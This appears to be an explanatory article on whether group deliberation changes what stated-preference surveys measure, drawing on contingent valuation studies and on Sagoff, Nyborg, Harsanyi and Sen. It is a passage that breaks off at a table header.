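# Citizen and consumer answers: does group discussion change what a stated preference measures?

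## What does it mean to answer as a consumer or as a citizen?

A stated preference is the answer a person gives when asked what they want, what they would pay, or what they think should happen. Economists, pollsters and public agencies collect such answers when market prices and election results don't provide the information they need. *Elicitation* is any procedure for getting people to state or reveal what they prefer or judge right, from a postal questionnaire to a weekend of organised debate. People asked what they want for themselves often answer differently from people asked what is right for everyone, and some argue that group discussion moves people from private answers to public ones. If so, a survey taken after discussion measures something new, and it is a mistake to treat it as a more stable measure of the old preference. The dispute developed mostly in environmental economics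 and political theory, but it also bears on which human judgments developers should use to train AI systems.

### How researchers ask

*Willingness to pay* is the most money a person says they would give up to obtain something. Researchers can estimate it for bread largely from sales figures, but nobody sells the continued existence of a protected forest, so they have to ask people. In *contingent valuation*, the researcher describes a change, attaches a cost to it, and asks people whether they would pay or how they would vote. Economists developed the method to supply figures for cost-benefit analysis, in which an agency adds up a project's gains and losses in money (Ovaskainen and Kniivilä 2005, *Consumer versus citizen preferences in contingent valuation*).

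The quantity has an exact definition. Let V be a person's well-being, y their income, z₀ the situation with the forest protected and z₁ the situation without protection. Willingness to pay (WTP) is then the sum that satisfies

V(y − WTP, z₀) = V(y, z₁).

Willingness to pay for a forest is the payment that leaves a person exactly as well off with the forest and less money as without the forest and with a full income. Few people know that amount offhand, so researchers usually name a sum and ask for a yes or a no. Ovaskainen and Kniivilä, who surveyed residents of eastern Finland by post in 2000, used six yearly sums between 50 and 900 Finnish marks (about 8 to 151 euros) and asked people who refused about half the sum. The share of people who accept each sum shows how willingness to pay varies across the population.

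A *choice experiment* estimates the same kind of figure less directly. People choose repeatedly between options that differ in several features, normally including price. Mouter and Chorus (2016), in *Value of Time*, gave each Dutch participant 16 such choices about commuting. In one, a route 11 minutes faster than the usual one cost 0.60 euros more. Anyone who takes the faster route values an hour saved at about 3.27 euros or more. From many such choices, a statistical model can estimate the rate at which people trade money for time.

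All of this can happen without respondents speaking to one another, but other methods add *deliberation*, meaning structured group discussion before people answer, usually with information supplied. In a citizens' jury, a small panel of residents hears witnesses over several days and delivers a joint recommendation. In a deliberative poll, a random sample answers the same questions before and after being briefed, discussing the issues in small groups and questioning experts. In deliberative monetary valuation, people discuss a good in a group and then state their willingness to pay for it, individually or as a group.

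### One forest, two questions

The Finnish survey concerned conservation areas in Ilomantsi. They cover about 20,000 hectares and include two national parks, a strict nature reserve and protected old-growth forest. The alternative was to end protection and use the land for timber, or possibly for peat or tourism. A hypothetical household nearby receives the questionnaire.

In the consumer version, Ovaskainen and Kniivilä told respondents to weigh the alternatives "solely from the point of view of your own welfare", then asked whether they would personally be willing to pay a given sum each year, as an extra tax, to keep the areas protected. This is a *consumer frame*, a setting or wording in which a person answers for their own benefit, usually with their own money. A household that walks in the forest every weekend has a reason to say yes, but one that never goes there and gets nothing from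 knowing the forest exists has a reason to say no.

Other households received a citizen version, which invited them to think as citizens about their own welfare and that of the whole society, and asked whether they would vote for protection if it cost them the same yearly sum. This is close to a *citizen frame*, in which a person judges what would be right or best for the whole community. The household that never visits may now say yes, because other people visit or because it thinks the species there ought to survive. Thinking as a citizen can also reduce support for protection. The weekend walkers might vote against it once they consider the forestry jobs it rules out.

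When the wording does not make clear whether to answer as a consumer or as a citizen, respondents have to guess. Nyborg (1996), in *The Political Man and Contingent Valuation*, compares an elected politician at work with the same politician in a grocery shop on the way home. People expect him to act for society, or at least for his voters, in parliament, but nobody minds if he buys the food he likes. A payment survey resembles both settings. The respondent trades income for a good, as in a market, but the good is public and the question looks like a ballot. Economic theory assumes that respondents answer as consumers, but Miller, Saunders and Tait (2016), in *Consumers or citizens*, say it is unresolved whether they do.

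### Four distinctions inside the two words

"Consumer" and "citizen" each have several meanings, and much of the literature switches between these meanings without notice. *Values, preferences, and the citizen-consumer distinction in cost-benefit analysis* (Orr, 2007) describes critics of cost-benefit analysis who want researchers to collect values instead of preferences and to address people as citizens instead of consumers, which are separate demands. In transport research, *The consumer-citizen duality* (Mouter, van Cranenburgh and van Wee) uses the phrase in its title for a gap between private choices and citizens' preferences over public goods and public means, which combines the questions of who benefits and who pays.

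One difference between answering as a consumer and as a citizen is whether respondents consider only their own interests or everyone's. Another is whose money they imagine spending. Mouter and Chorus point out that standard travel surveys ask people to imagine paying from their own after-tax income, whereas governments mostly build roads with taxes they have already collected. Someone could be more careful with 60 cents of their own than with 60 cents of public money while still considering the same people's interests.

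Answering as a consumer or as a citizen can also mean reporting a different kind of attitude, a want or a judgment. Keat (1994) explains this distinction in *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment*, which examines the work of Mark Sagoff, the philosopher most closely associated with the citizen-consumer contrast. A want is a fact about a person, who does not have to justify it, whereas a judgment is a claim that can be true or false and for which others can ask for reasons. Keat's example is a polluted river. Someone who says that clean water gives them pleasure is describing their own well-being, while someone who calls the pollution a desecration is claiming that it is wrong, and could be mistaken. Keat also warns that refusing to name a price does not prove that a person is making a moral judgment. People also refuse to price a friendship, and they may be thinking only of what the friend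 means to them.

Whether an answer is a judgment or a want doesn't determine whose interests it concerns. "This diet is best for me" is a judgment about the speaker's own interest, and it may well be false. "I want everyone to have a forest nearby" is a want that includes other people.

The last difference is the act that the respondent imagines, which is buying for a consumer and voting for a citizen. *Consumer vs. Citizen willingness to pay for restaurant food safety* (2014) uses this difference to compare the "voting citizen" with the "buying consumer".

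Actual survey questions combine these components in different ways:

| Question | Who benefits | Whose money | Imagined act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, consumer version (Ovaskainen and Kniivilä) | Respondent | Respondent's, by a new tax | Paying |
| Forest, citizen version (Ovaskainen and Kniivilä) | Respondent and the rest of society | Respondent's, by a new tax | Voting |
| Faster, dearer route to work (Mouter and Chorus) | Respondent | Respondent's | Choosing a route |
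| Wider road, dearer commute (Mouter and Chorus) | Respondent | Respondent's | Backing a policy |
| Wider road, paid from existing taxes (Mouter and Chorus) | Respondent | Public | Backing a policy |
| Wider road that the respondent never uses (Mouter and Chorus) | 100,000 other commuters | Public | Backing a policy |
| Same road, personal contribution (Mouter and Chorus) | 100,000 other commuters | Respondent's | Contributing |

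The two forest questions keep the money the same but change both the beneficiaries and the act, so a difference between their results could come from either. The road questions separate the components better. The table has no column for the kind of attitude because none of these wordings determines which kind a person reports. A person asked how they would vote may report a considered judgment about the public good or simply say what they would like.

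### Tastes, values and commitments

Economists had versions of the idea long before they had these surveys. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Kenneth Arrow assumed that each person can rank whole states of society. A ranking based only on what the person consumes reflects their *tastes*, and one that also draws on general standards of equity reflects their *values*. Arrow held that markets take account only of tastes, but that values matter most in working out what is best for society. He did not think the line was sharp, since enjoying a neighbour's well-kept lawn is psychologically only slightly different from enjoying one's own. Formal analysis also cannot determine which preferences ought to count, because that decision is itself a value judgment.

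John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, drew the line elsewhere. On his account each person has a utility function, which expresses what they actually prefer on whatever basis, and also a social welfare function of their own, which expresses what they would prefer on impersonal grounds alone. To be impersonal is to choose as if one had an equal chance of turning out to be anyone in the society. With n people, each chance is 1/n, so a rational impersonal judge ranks outcomes by average utility:

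W = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n.

Suppose protecting a forest raises the utility of one villager, a hiker, by 6 and of another, a retired teacher, by 1, but lowers that of a third, a sawmill worker, by 10. The hiker personally prefers protection but, judging impersonally, should oppose it because the average change is −1. Nyborg keeps Harsanyi's two rankings but drops the averaging rule, so that people can hold different ethical views. She calls the public ranking a *subjective social welfare function*, meaning a person's own ranking of outcomes by how good they are for society as a whole.

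Later authors often cite Arrow and Harsanyi together, but their distinctions differ. A hiker whose actual preferences reflect a concern for fairness is expressing values in Arrow's sense. In Harsanyi's scheme, that concern still belongs to the hiker's personal utility function, because it is part of what the hiker actually prefers. Harsanyi would count a judgment as impersonal only if it gave the hiker's own position no special weight.

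Amartya Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, shifted attention from rankings to motives. His example is the torture of other people. If knowing about it makes you ill, your concern is *sympathy*, because your own welfare suffers. If it leaves you no worse off but you think it wrong and are ready to act against it, your concern is *commitment*. A household might pay for the forest because its neighbours' disappointment would spoil its own summer, or because it believes that clearing old forest is wrong, and it would tick the same box either way. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), an essay on this part of his work, holds that commitment matters most because it separates what people choose from what is good for them. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that the real difference between sympathy and commitment is the reason for the choice, not how much welfare the person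 expects from it. If Peacock is right, a payment figure alone cannot show which motive produced it.

### Two readings of an answer given after discussion

Suppose the household near Ilomantsi says it would pay 20 euros a year, spends a weekend discussing the forest with neighbours and foresters, and then says 60. How to interpret the change depends on whether both answers measure the same *construct*, the underlying thing that a researcher means a question to measure. A bathroom scale that shows 70, 71 and 69 kilograms on three mornings measures one construct with some error. A tape measure gives a different number for the same person because it measures a different construct, not because it measures weight more accurately.

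On the *same-construct reading*, 20 and 60 both measure one preference, and the later figure does so with less error and more information. The household may not have thought about its budget at first, or known which species live in the forest. New facts may change how much the forest is worth to it, but the figure still measures that value. Lienhoop and MacMillan take roughly this view of the Market Stall, a group-based form of contingent valuation. They found that low motivation, standardised information and time pressure kept people in ordinary interviews from considering their preferences carefully. In the Market Stall, more people answered, and their social and economic background better explained the sums they gave. James Fishkin, the political scientist who devised the deliberative poll, reasons similarly in a passage quoted in *Changing hats* (Hughes and Pollard, 2014). He would give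 less weight to opinions that people have barely thought about, until those opinions have survived serious discussion.

On the *different-construct reading*, the 20 euros measure a private preference and the 60 euros measure a public judgment, perhaps about what a household ought to contribute. Hughes and Pollard cite John Stuart Mill, who expected a similar shift from public life, where a citizen who takes part must settle conflicting claims "by another rule than his private partialities". They also cite the political theorist Simone Chambers, who reports a widespread belief that discussion under good conditions encourages a public-spirited attitude. That belief is consistent with the different-construct reading but does not establish it, because people who come to care more about their neighbours may still be stating their own preferences.

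The size of the change does not show whether a household switched from answering as a consumer to answering as a citizen. Better information could triple a private valuation, and a household that said 20 both times might have meant "what it is worth to us" on Friday and "our fair share" on Sunday.

If both numbers measure the same construct, an agency that has both can discard 20 as preliminary and use 60. If the constructs differ, 20 remains the better evidence of what the forest is worth to the household itself, and entering 60 as the household's private benefit would be a mistake. *The citizen and consumer perspectives*, an economics chapter, makes the point that a sum someone reports from a social point of view does not reflect that person's own utility. In that case, an agency that surveyed people only after discussion would have no measure of private benefit.

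## What is the argument that discussion changes what an answer measures?

The household near Ilomantsi said 20 euros before its weekend of discussion and 60 afterwards. The argument for treating the two sums as measurements of different things runs as follows:

1. People hold wants, which concern their own lives, and judgments, which concern what their community ought to do.
2. The setting of a question, including its wording, selects which of the two they report.
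3. Group discussion of a public matter is a setting that calls for judgments.
4. So an answer given after such a discussion reports a judgment, and if the person was reporting a want beforehand, the two answers measure different things.

The argument's claims about wants, judgments and settings come mostly from Mark Sagoff, who was writing against cost-benefit analysis in the United States, and its claims about discussion come mostly from political theorists. The "if" in the last step is important because someone who was already answering as a citizen on Friday has no role to switch to by Sunday.

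### Wants, judgments and the price of an opinion

Sagoff (1981), in *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima*, uses his own behavior to argue that what he wants as a consumer is inconsistent with what he thinks right as a citizen. He once had a couple of traffic tickets fixed, which saved him fifty dollars, and then helped vote the corrupt judge out of office. He speeds, but wants the police to enforce the speed limit. He buys drinks in disposable bottles because returning bottles is a bother, but urges his state senator to outlaw disposables. He applauds the Endangered Species Act, although he has no use for the Colorado squawfish.

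Some of these confessions are weaker evidence than he thinks. If he returns one bottle, he has to make a trip and the country stays about as littered as before, while a law changes what everybody does. A person with a single, stable ranking of preferences could therefore skip the trip and still lobby for the ban. Economists call this a free-rider problem, and it involves no change of role. His concern for the squawfish is harder to explain that way, because he expects no benefit from the fish whatever other people do, though an economist might count that concern as one more preference.

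More fundamentally, Sagoff (1981) argues in *Economic Theory and Environmental Law* that pricing judgments is a *category mistake*, a term he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A category mistake treats something as if it belonged to a logical type other than its own. Calling the square root of four white, for example, is senseless rather than merely false, because numbers have no colour. Sagoff thinks it equally senseless to ask what people would pay for their opinions about what the nation should do. When Milton Friedman proposed school vouchers, nobody asked how much he would pay to see them introduced. His idea was about public education, and the sensible response was to ask whether he was right.

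An environmental example is Lange's metalmark, an endangered butterfly that lived on a few acres of Californian dunes that people also used for dirt bikes and dune buggies. An economist might ask whether the bikers would pay more to ride there than butterfly enthusiasts would pay to keep them out. The Endangered Species Act prevented the Fish and Wildlife Service from asking this, and the Service acquired the land. Sagoff argues that a biker's bid measures how much the biker wants to ride, while a bid from someone who thinks it wrong to destroy a species measures how strongly that person holds the view. On his account, strength of feeling is not evidence that a view is correct, and people who want creationism taught in public schools can also raise a lot of money. He adds that economists, who believe policy should be efficient, expect others to answer that belief with arguments and do not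 survey one another to find out what they would pay for it.

An economist can accept most of this and still ask people what they would pay. Norton (1994), in *Economists' Preferences and the Preferences of Economists*, describes how the profession handles people who believe that wild species have value in their own right. Researchers ask what such a person would pay to protect a species they will never use, call the result "existence value", and don't claim to have captured the moral point. Used this way, the price measures how strongly the person feels, which Sagoff agrees it can do. The mistake comes if an analyst then counts the sum as a benefit to the person who named it, or lets the total decide whether the species ought to survive. This narrower criticism is easier to defend, and it is enough for the argument about discussion.

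Sagoff kept to the distinction for decades. In *Aggregation and Deliberation in Valuing Environmental Public-Goods* (1998), he presents it as a contrast between Kantian political theory, which starts from principles, and utilitarian theory, which starts from preferences. He takes people's judgments about policy to express principled views. A review of one of his later books, *Price Principle and the Environment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports that he applied the same position to whales, holding that most people who want to save them do not expect to be better off for it.

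### The ski resort at Mineral King

Sagoff's best-known illustration comes from his book *The Economy of the Earth*, first published in 1988. In *The Allocation and Distribution of Resources* (2007), a chapter in the later edition, he describes asking his environmental ethics students to read the Supreme Court's opinion in *Sierra Club v. Morton*. The case concerned a Forest Service decision to lease the Mineral King Valley, a near-wilderness beside Sequoia National Park, to Walt Disney Enterprises. Disney planned a $35 million ski resort for 14,000 visitors a day, and California proposed a 20-mile highway to it. Sagoff asked the students who had visited the valley, or would visit it while it remained undeveloped. About six raised their hands. One student said there were too many mosquitoes, and another complained that there were no movies.

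Keat retells what happened next. Many of the students said enthusiastically that they would visit the resort. Asked whether the government should allow it, they were almost unanimously against, and thought the plan loathsome. (The valley's defenders got their way in the end. According to Earthjustice, the Sierra Club lost at the Supreme Court but amended its suit and blocked the resort again, Disney gave up, and the valley later became part of the park.)

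This is a classroom anecdote about students who had chosen a course on environmental ethics and had just read about a threatened valley. The pattern is still believable, and it fits the claim that the role people answer in can depend on the question, since the same students gave both answers in the same room. But it isn't evidence about discussion, because Sagoff only had to change the question to get a different answer.

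A person can also say both "I would go" and "it should not be built" without contradiction, just as a person can enjoy a cigarette and favour a tax on tobacco. A survey repeated after a weekend of discussion is a harder case, because respondents see the same words both times. If they switch from answering as consumers to answering as citizens, something other than the wording must have caused the switch.

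### How a setting tells people what to report

Sagoff thought that the setting could change what an answer measures. The economist Richard Musgrave had observed that people have social motives in both private and public choices. Sagoff replied that the situation, "or the way that a question is put", determines which motives matter in a given answer. Some economists' work supported his view. Gerhard Colm held that people are guided by an image of the good society when they vote and by personal wants when they shop. Stephen Marglin considered the possibility that a person's market and political preferences are inconsistent. He saw that "optimal" would then have no clear meaning, since a policy could be best by one set of preferences and not by the other.

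Arild Vatn, an institutional economist, argues that people pick up the role from the rules of the valuation method. He treats the method as an institution, a set of rules about who takes part and in what capacity, what they may contribute (a sum of money, a ranking, an argument) and how the organisers turn those contributions into a result. People infer from these rules what kind of reasoning is wanted, roughly "what is best for me?" or "what is best for us?". A postal form asking what your household would pay looks like a transaction, while a meeting where neighbours question witnesses and write a recommendation looks like public business. Bartkowski reports in *Beyond rationality towards reasonableness* that Vatn and other critics think ordinary valuation surveys discourage respondents from thinking about society and future generations, because respondents answer in isolation and the method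 assumes that they are maximising their own welfare.

Sagoff, however, names answering a survey, along with voting, as an example of acting in a political context, where people are likely to express their preferences as citizens. If he is right, the household may already have been answering as citizens on Friday, and the weekend's discussion improved that judgment. The argument of the critics Bartkowski describes depends on Friday's answer being a consumer's answer.

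Both could be right about different questionnaires. The consumer version of the Finnish survey told people to consider only their own welfare. People answering an opinion poll on whether the government should protect more forest are giving a view about policy from the start. So the argument that discussion changes what an answer measures is most plausible where the first question was about personal payment, and much less plausible where it was about policy.

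### Why talking in company might change the role

The political theorist Jon Elster gave the classic account in his 1986 essay *The Market and the Forum*. In a debate about a common decision, a speaker gains little support by saying that a proposal is good for the speaker. The others want a reason that counts for them too, so the speaker has to look for one. Elster thought speakers might also come to believe what they at first merely said, because people find it uncomfortable to keep professing one thing while wanting another. David Miller argued in 1992 that narrowly self-regarding preferences tend to drop out of public debate for much the same reason. Robert Goodin used the word "laundering" for the way people filter their own preferences before presenting them in public. Sagoff adds that a private stake, which counts in a speaker's favour in a market, counts against the speaker in debate,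 because listeners grow more suspicious of talk about the public interest as the speaker's stake gets larger.

Imagine a sawmill owner at the weekend meeting near Ilomantsi. If the owner says "My mill needs the timber", the neighbours can reply that this is the owner's problem. If the owner says instead "Forty families here live off the timber", that is a public reason, which the neighbours can check and dispute. The owner may not care about the families, but after using them as an argument, the owner can't easily object if someone shows that a protected forest would provide a living for sixty.

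The need to give public reasons explains what people say aloud, and it applies directly when a group openly agrees on a sum. It doesn't yet explain what people write on a confidential form afterwards. Discussion can change those answers only if its effect outlasts the conversation, either because people have come to believe the reasons they gave in public or because they still think of the question as a public one.

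If the weekend made the household care more about the forest for its own sake, 60 euros may accurately measure a want that has grown. The answer measures something different only if the household now takes the question to be about what people ought to pay. Sagoff does not separate these two possibilities cleanly. He says that politics should be creative and should change people's values, which is a claim about changing the values people hold, not only about selecting which ones they report. People may also name a higher sum because they would feel mean naming a low one in front of their neighbours, which would be a measurement error in either case.

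Norton uses the convention that drafted the United States Constitution to show how an occasion can give people the role of citizen. The delegates still had households and businesses, and a merchant among them could work out what federal control of interstate commerce would cost him. But a delegate who decided on that basis alone would have been a bad citizen, because the convention existed to write rules for everybody's future dealings. In Sagoff's terms, Norton writes, appointment as delegates transformed consumers into citizens. He is most interested in the change in time scale. "The rhubarb is beautiful this week" is a good reason to buy it at a market stall, but delegates at a convention need reasons that take their grandchildren into account.

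Goodin, whom Sagoff quotes, gives a reason why the two time scales are hard to merge. Individuals sensibly give less weight to benefits they may not live to enjoy. A society outlives its members, so it has no reason to discount the future on that ground. If a household valued the forest over its own remaining years and then over two centuries, it would be answering two different questions, and averaging the results would answer neither.

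Norton allows that some delegates no doubt had personal gain in mind, and says he is open-minded about how sharply the two contexts divide. A weekend meeting in a municipal hall is also much less formal than a constitutional convention. Norton still thinks that communities drawing up long-term plans for an ecosystem are closer to the delegates than to shoppers. This gives the argument some support, but he offers it as a comparison, not a finding.

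### Tidying preferences or moralising them

Organisers hold discussions for different purposes. Alex Lo and Clive Spash, writing about deliberative monetary valuation, distinguish *preference economisation* from *preference moralisation*. In economisation, discussion helps people form the preferences that economic theory requires. They learn about the good, consider their budgets, and arrive at a sum they can stand by. In moralisation, discussion leads people to set private interest aside and consider what would be right or fair for the group. Lo and Spash want to move beyond both to procedures that leave room for several kinds of value at once.

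Their contrast shows that "group discussion" is too broad a term for the third step, which holds, at most, for discussions organised as a joint search for what the community should do. A group discussion in which the facilitator keeps asking "and could your household afford that?" is still a consumer setting.

In Lienhoop and MacMillan's Market Stall, people's sums fitted their backgrounds more closely, which looks more like economisation. If the discussion had turned participants into citizens judging on impersonal grounds, their personal circumstances would probably have mattered less. This inference is not certain, because a citizen may think that richer households ought to pay more and answer accordingly.

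Kenter (2015) reports that frameworks for valuing nature increasingly include shared or social values as a distinct category. But researchers choose the categories, and their choice does not establish that any particular discussion produces such values.

### The rival: what people would think if they had thought about it

James Fishkin and the political scientist Robert Luskin, who worked together on deliberative polls, give the best version of the same-construct reading. It assumes that each person has a "full-consideration attitude", the one they would hold with full information and after proper reflection, including reflection on other people's arguments. Answers given before and after discussion both measure this attitude. Off-the-cuff answers to a pollster may be far from it, and balanced briefing and discussion bring people's answers closer.

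This account has an advantage for deliberative polls. If the questionnaires before and after discussion both ask what the government should do about forests, both ask for a citizen's answer, and there is no obvious reason to suppose that people changed roles. The account can also explain why people might sound more public-spirited after discussion. Someone who has thought properly about a forest has presumably thought about the sawmill worker, so concern for others would be part of what fuller consideration produces, and the two questionnaires need not measure different things.

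But nobody can observe the full-consideration attitude directly, so if every change that follows a good discussion counts as movement towards it, no result could count against the theory. Different questions would also remain different even with complete information. A household could know everything about the forest, reflect for a year, and still give different answers to "what is it worth to us?" and "what should each household contribute?". Lack of information was not why Sagoff bought disposable bottles. More reflection might have improved both his opinion of the law and his shopping without making them agree.

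So the full-consideration view is the better starting assumption for questions about policy. For questions about personal payment, it leaves open whether people are still trying to answer the same question they began with.

### Objections from people who share the goal

Keat agrees with much of Sagoff's attack on cost-benefit analysis but thinks Sagoff misidentifies the conflict. Keat argues that consumption is itself a shared value in the United States, where many people believe that a good society gives everyone ample opportunity to enjoy what money buys. If Sagoff had asked his students to consider other people's pleasure in the ski resort as well as their own, they would have faced a conflict between nature and consumption while answering as citizens. They might still have rejected the resort, but approving it would have been just as public-minded.

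The best reply is to concede the point. Keat has refuted a forecast about what citizens will say, but the argument about measurement requires only that citizens are answering a different question from the one consumers answer. Conceding the point does mean that researchers cannot recognise a citizen's answer by its being greener or more generous. As Keat points out, citizens might even decide that cost-benefit analysis is the best way to settle environmental questions, which would be a public judgment in favour of counting private preferences.

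Keat also objects that shoppers make judgments about what would be good for them, and that these judgments can be wrong. One can add that shoppers also act on principle, as Sagoff did when he bought his mixers in returnable bottles. Assigning wants to the shop and judgments to the public meeting is therefore too simple. A defender can answer that Sagoff's argument allows for exceptions, since he describes only what people will "probably" do in a market and are "likely" to do in politics.

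With that answer, the steps become claims about tendencies, and the conclusion changes. Suppose 30 of 100 people answer as citizens before a discussion and 70 do so afterwards. Both averages then mix private wants and public judgments, but in different proportions, and part of the difference between the averages comes from that change in proportions. This is a weaker claim than the idea that discussion replaces one construct with another, but it is probably closer to what happens if the argument is right at all.

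Orr's point that critics make two separate demands exposes another gap in the argument. The category mistake concerns the difference between a judgment and a want, while the change of role concerns whose interests a person considers, so discussion could affect one without affecting the other. In practice, discussion may change both together, since having to give reasons could push people towards judgments, and having to give those reasons to neighbours could push them towards common interests. This is a plausible causal claim about groups, and it needs evidence from groups.

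A more practical objection is that people's judgments must take costs into account. Sagoff cites a national survey in which 42 per cent of respondents, the largest group, chose the statement that environmental standards cannot be too high and must keep improving regardless of cost. In a Harris poll of October 1979, 45 per cent wanted the toughest possible standards even if these raised costs, 36 per cent would accept somewhat lower standards if they were cheaper, and 12 per cent said it depended. Neither question named a sum, so respondents could easily support strict standards without considering how much they would cost.

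Sagoff calls it foolish to base policy exclusively on the hope of a natural and safe world, and he accepts cost-effectiveness analysis, which looks for the cheapest way to reach a goal that people have chosen on other grounds. But this leaves cost out of the choice of goal, where it often matters too. In 1977 the Secretary of Labor cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Deciding whether to cut it further, to a tenth of a part, means deciding how much safety workers are owed, and nobody could do that sensibly without knowing the cost.

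A better reply makes the cost part of what people judge. "We should protect this forest even if it costs every household 60 euros a year" is a claim about what the community ought to do. People can argue about it, it may be wrong, and no one who asserts it is buying an opinion. But this reply also somewhat weakens the charge of a category mistake, because it makes a referendum-style valuation question a legitimate way to collect citizens' judgments.

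Economists also suspect that talk of higher roles hides a wish to overrule people. Resources for the Future's *Environmental Economics Not Dead but Thriving* gives the view of Kopp, who answered Sagoff's criticisms. Kopp thinks that philosophers and economists could agree on a list of what makes a life go well but disagree about how to weight the items, because economists reject paternalism. One of Norton's economist friends made the point by asking who should decide what is best for individuals if they do not. Norton answers that one can doubt whether an addict's choices serve the addict's welfare without giving up on democracy.

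The suspicion is fair when an organiser runs a discussion and then says that only the later answers count. It applies less to someone who claims that answers given before and after discussion measure different things, because that person has a reason to keep both.

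## Is a citizen just a consumer who cares about others?

A household that would pay for a forest it never visits may still be answering as a consumer. It may like its neighbours to be happy, or old trees to stay standing, and pay for that as it would for anything else it likes. Many economists prefer this explanation because it needs only one set of preferences per person. If they are right, a weekend of discussion can make people care more about their neighbours, but it can't switch them to a second set of preferences, because they have only one. The 20 euros and the 60 euros would then both measure the household's own preferences.

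### One ranking or two

In the one-ranking model, a person has a single utility function, and other people's welfare enters it alongside their own. Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, writes the function for person i as

Uᵢ = Uᵢ(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ).

Here v₁ is the first person's private utility, which depends on what that person consumes and on public goods such as forests, and v₂ to vₙ are the private utilities of the other people. A selfish person's U depends only on their own v. *Respondents to Contingent Valuation Surveys* (Rolfe and Bennett, 1996) defended this model against the idea of separate citizen values. In one of its examples, a purely selfish consumer would not buy a birthday present for a child, but a parent will if the child's utility enters the parent's function.

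Economists who work this way see little reason to ask about motives. Freeman, whom Nyborg quotes, remarked that studies of the demand for cars don't separate "prestige value" from "speed value", and asked why motives should matter more for nature that people value but never use. The drawback is that if everything a person chooses counts as serving that person's interests, nobody can ever act against their own interests. Hart and Latacz-Lohmann recall that Sen called this assumption "definitional egoism".

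Nyborg's alternative, which she set out in 1996 and again in *Homo Economicus and Homo Politicus* (2000), gives each person two rankings. One is personal well-being, v. The other is the subjective social welfare function,

W = W(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ),

in which the person weighs everybody's well-being as they think right. Her argument for the second ranking starts from ordinary welfare economics, which already needs a "planner" or "ethical observer" to decide how much one person's gain counts against another's loss. In a democracy, anybody could become prime minister or take a job as a government economist. It would be strange if only the people who did so had a view about the common good.

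The formulas for U and W look the same, and both turn everyone's well-being into one number, but the numbers mean different things and apply to different choices. A person acts on U in every choice, in the shop and at the ballot box, and U may favour the person's own children as heavily as the person likes. W is a judgment about society, and the person acts on it only when choosing on society's behalf. All other choices are based on v.

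Other views fall in between. Common, Blamey and Norton (1993), in *Sustainability and Environmental Valuation*, describe a model by Margolis in which people pursue their own interests and those of a group, and divide their resources between the two according to a rule. Nyborg also doubts that people always switch completely from one ranking to the other, but assumes they do to keep the mathematics simple.

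### Three truthful answers from one person

Nyborg's model shows how much the choice of ranking can alter a stated sum. Take a small improvement in a public good, Δy. Let m be the extra well-being a person gets from one more euro, and g the extra well-being from one more unit of the good. A consumer's willingness to pay is

p = (g / m) × Δy.

A citizen has to think about everybody. Let Mᵢ be the amount by which the respondent thinks social welfare rises when person i gets one more euro, and Gᵢ the amount by which it rises when person i gets one more unit of the good. If person i's income changes by Δxᵢ, the change in social welfare is

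ΔW = (M₁Δx₁ + … + MₙΔxₙ) + (G₁ + … + Gₙ) × Δy.

The most the respondent can approve of paying is the sum that makes ΔW zero. But that sum depends on what other people pay, which questionnaires often leave out because a consumer doesn't need to know it. A respondent who assumes that everyone will pay the same amount arrives at

a = (G₁ + … + Gₙ) / (M₁ + … + Mₙ) × Δy,

whereas one who imagines paying for the whole thing alone arrives at

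s = (G₁ + … + Gₙ) / M(own) × Δy.

Suppose a village has two inhabitants, a hiker to whom protecting the forest is worth 30 euros and a teacher to whom it is worth 10. An extra euro benefits them equally, and both are utilitarians, who give everyone's well-being equal weight. If the teacher is asked the most she would pay to protect the forest, she can truthfully say 10 euros (what it is worth to her), 20 (what each of them should be ready to pay) or 40 (what she should be ready to pay if nobody else will).

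The respondent's answer as the only payer, s, grows with the population. If she is a utilitarian who believes that everyone has her tastes and income, a equals p, but s equals n times p. Nyborg's example is Norway, which then had 4.3 million inhabitants. If an improvement is worth 0.1 cent a year to such a respondent personally, her answer as the only payer is 4,300 dollars a year.

That figure comes from a formula meant for small payments, and 4,300 dollars is not small. As the respondent gives up more income, each remaining dollar matters more to her, so in practice s stops rising when the income she has left is near the least she thinks she can live on. Nyborg uses this to explain some odd results in the valuation literature. Surveys regularly find a few people who offer a huge share of their income for something they will never see. Desvousges and colleagues (1993) found that people would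 pay no more to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000, which makes sense for someone who has already offered all she can spare for the 2,000. Many people also refuse to say how much compensation they would accept for losing a public good. A utilitarian answering for society could refuse because there may be no increase in her own income that outweighs a loss to millions, although economists have taken such refusals as a sign that people believe nature has rights.

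Nyborg offers these only as partial explanations. Hanemann, whom she cites, disputed one of the findings she explains, arguing that most valuation surveys do yield higher sums for larger benefits.

### What respondents said about the birds

Her best evidence that people think this way comes from Schkade and Payne (1993). They asked Americans how much their household would agree to pay each year, in higher prices, for wire nets to keep migrating waterfowl out of waste-oil ponds. One respondent thought that if everybody had to pay, everybody could manage "at least 25 bucks a year". Another thought a couple of dollars per household seemed reasonable and settled on $5. A third said that an additional $1,000 a year was not a lot, but would not like to spend more than that because things were "pretty tight".

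Of the sample, 41 per cent mentioned that no household would have to give much if everyone did their part. These people averaged 33 dollars, against 99 dollars overall, so the other 59 per cent averaged about 145. Nyborg interprets the first group as citizens who expected to share the cost, and the second as a mixture of consumers and citizens who imagined paying alone. The averages fit this account, because in her model a is close to p and s is far above both.

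The remarks count against a purely self-interested respondent, who has no use for information about other people's payments, but not against a consumer who cares about others. If I care about your well-being, I care about your bank balance too, so the largest charge I will approve is smaller when you also have to pay it. Bergstrom reaches this conclusion with a single utility function. His example is a survey question about the most a household would pay for a ten per cent increase in the number of whooping cranes. The question could mean "if the increase depended on you alone" or "if you and people like you all paid this in tax", and he expects altruistic people to name a much larger sum under the first meaning. These two sums are Nyborg's s and a, obtained without a second ranking.

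Some of Schkade and Payne's respondents may not have used either kind of ranking. Saying that a sum "would more than cover it" sounds like an estimate of each household's share of the cost of wire nets.

### Why mixed answers do not add up

In the village of two, protection is worth 30 + 10 = 40 euros. The total that an agency gets by adding up survey answers depends on how each person understood the question:

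| Hiker answers as | Teacher answers as | Hiker | Teacher | Total |
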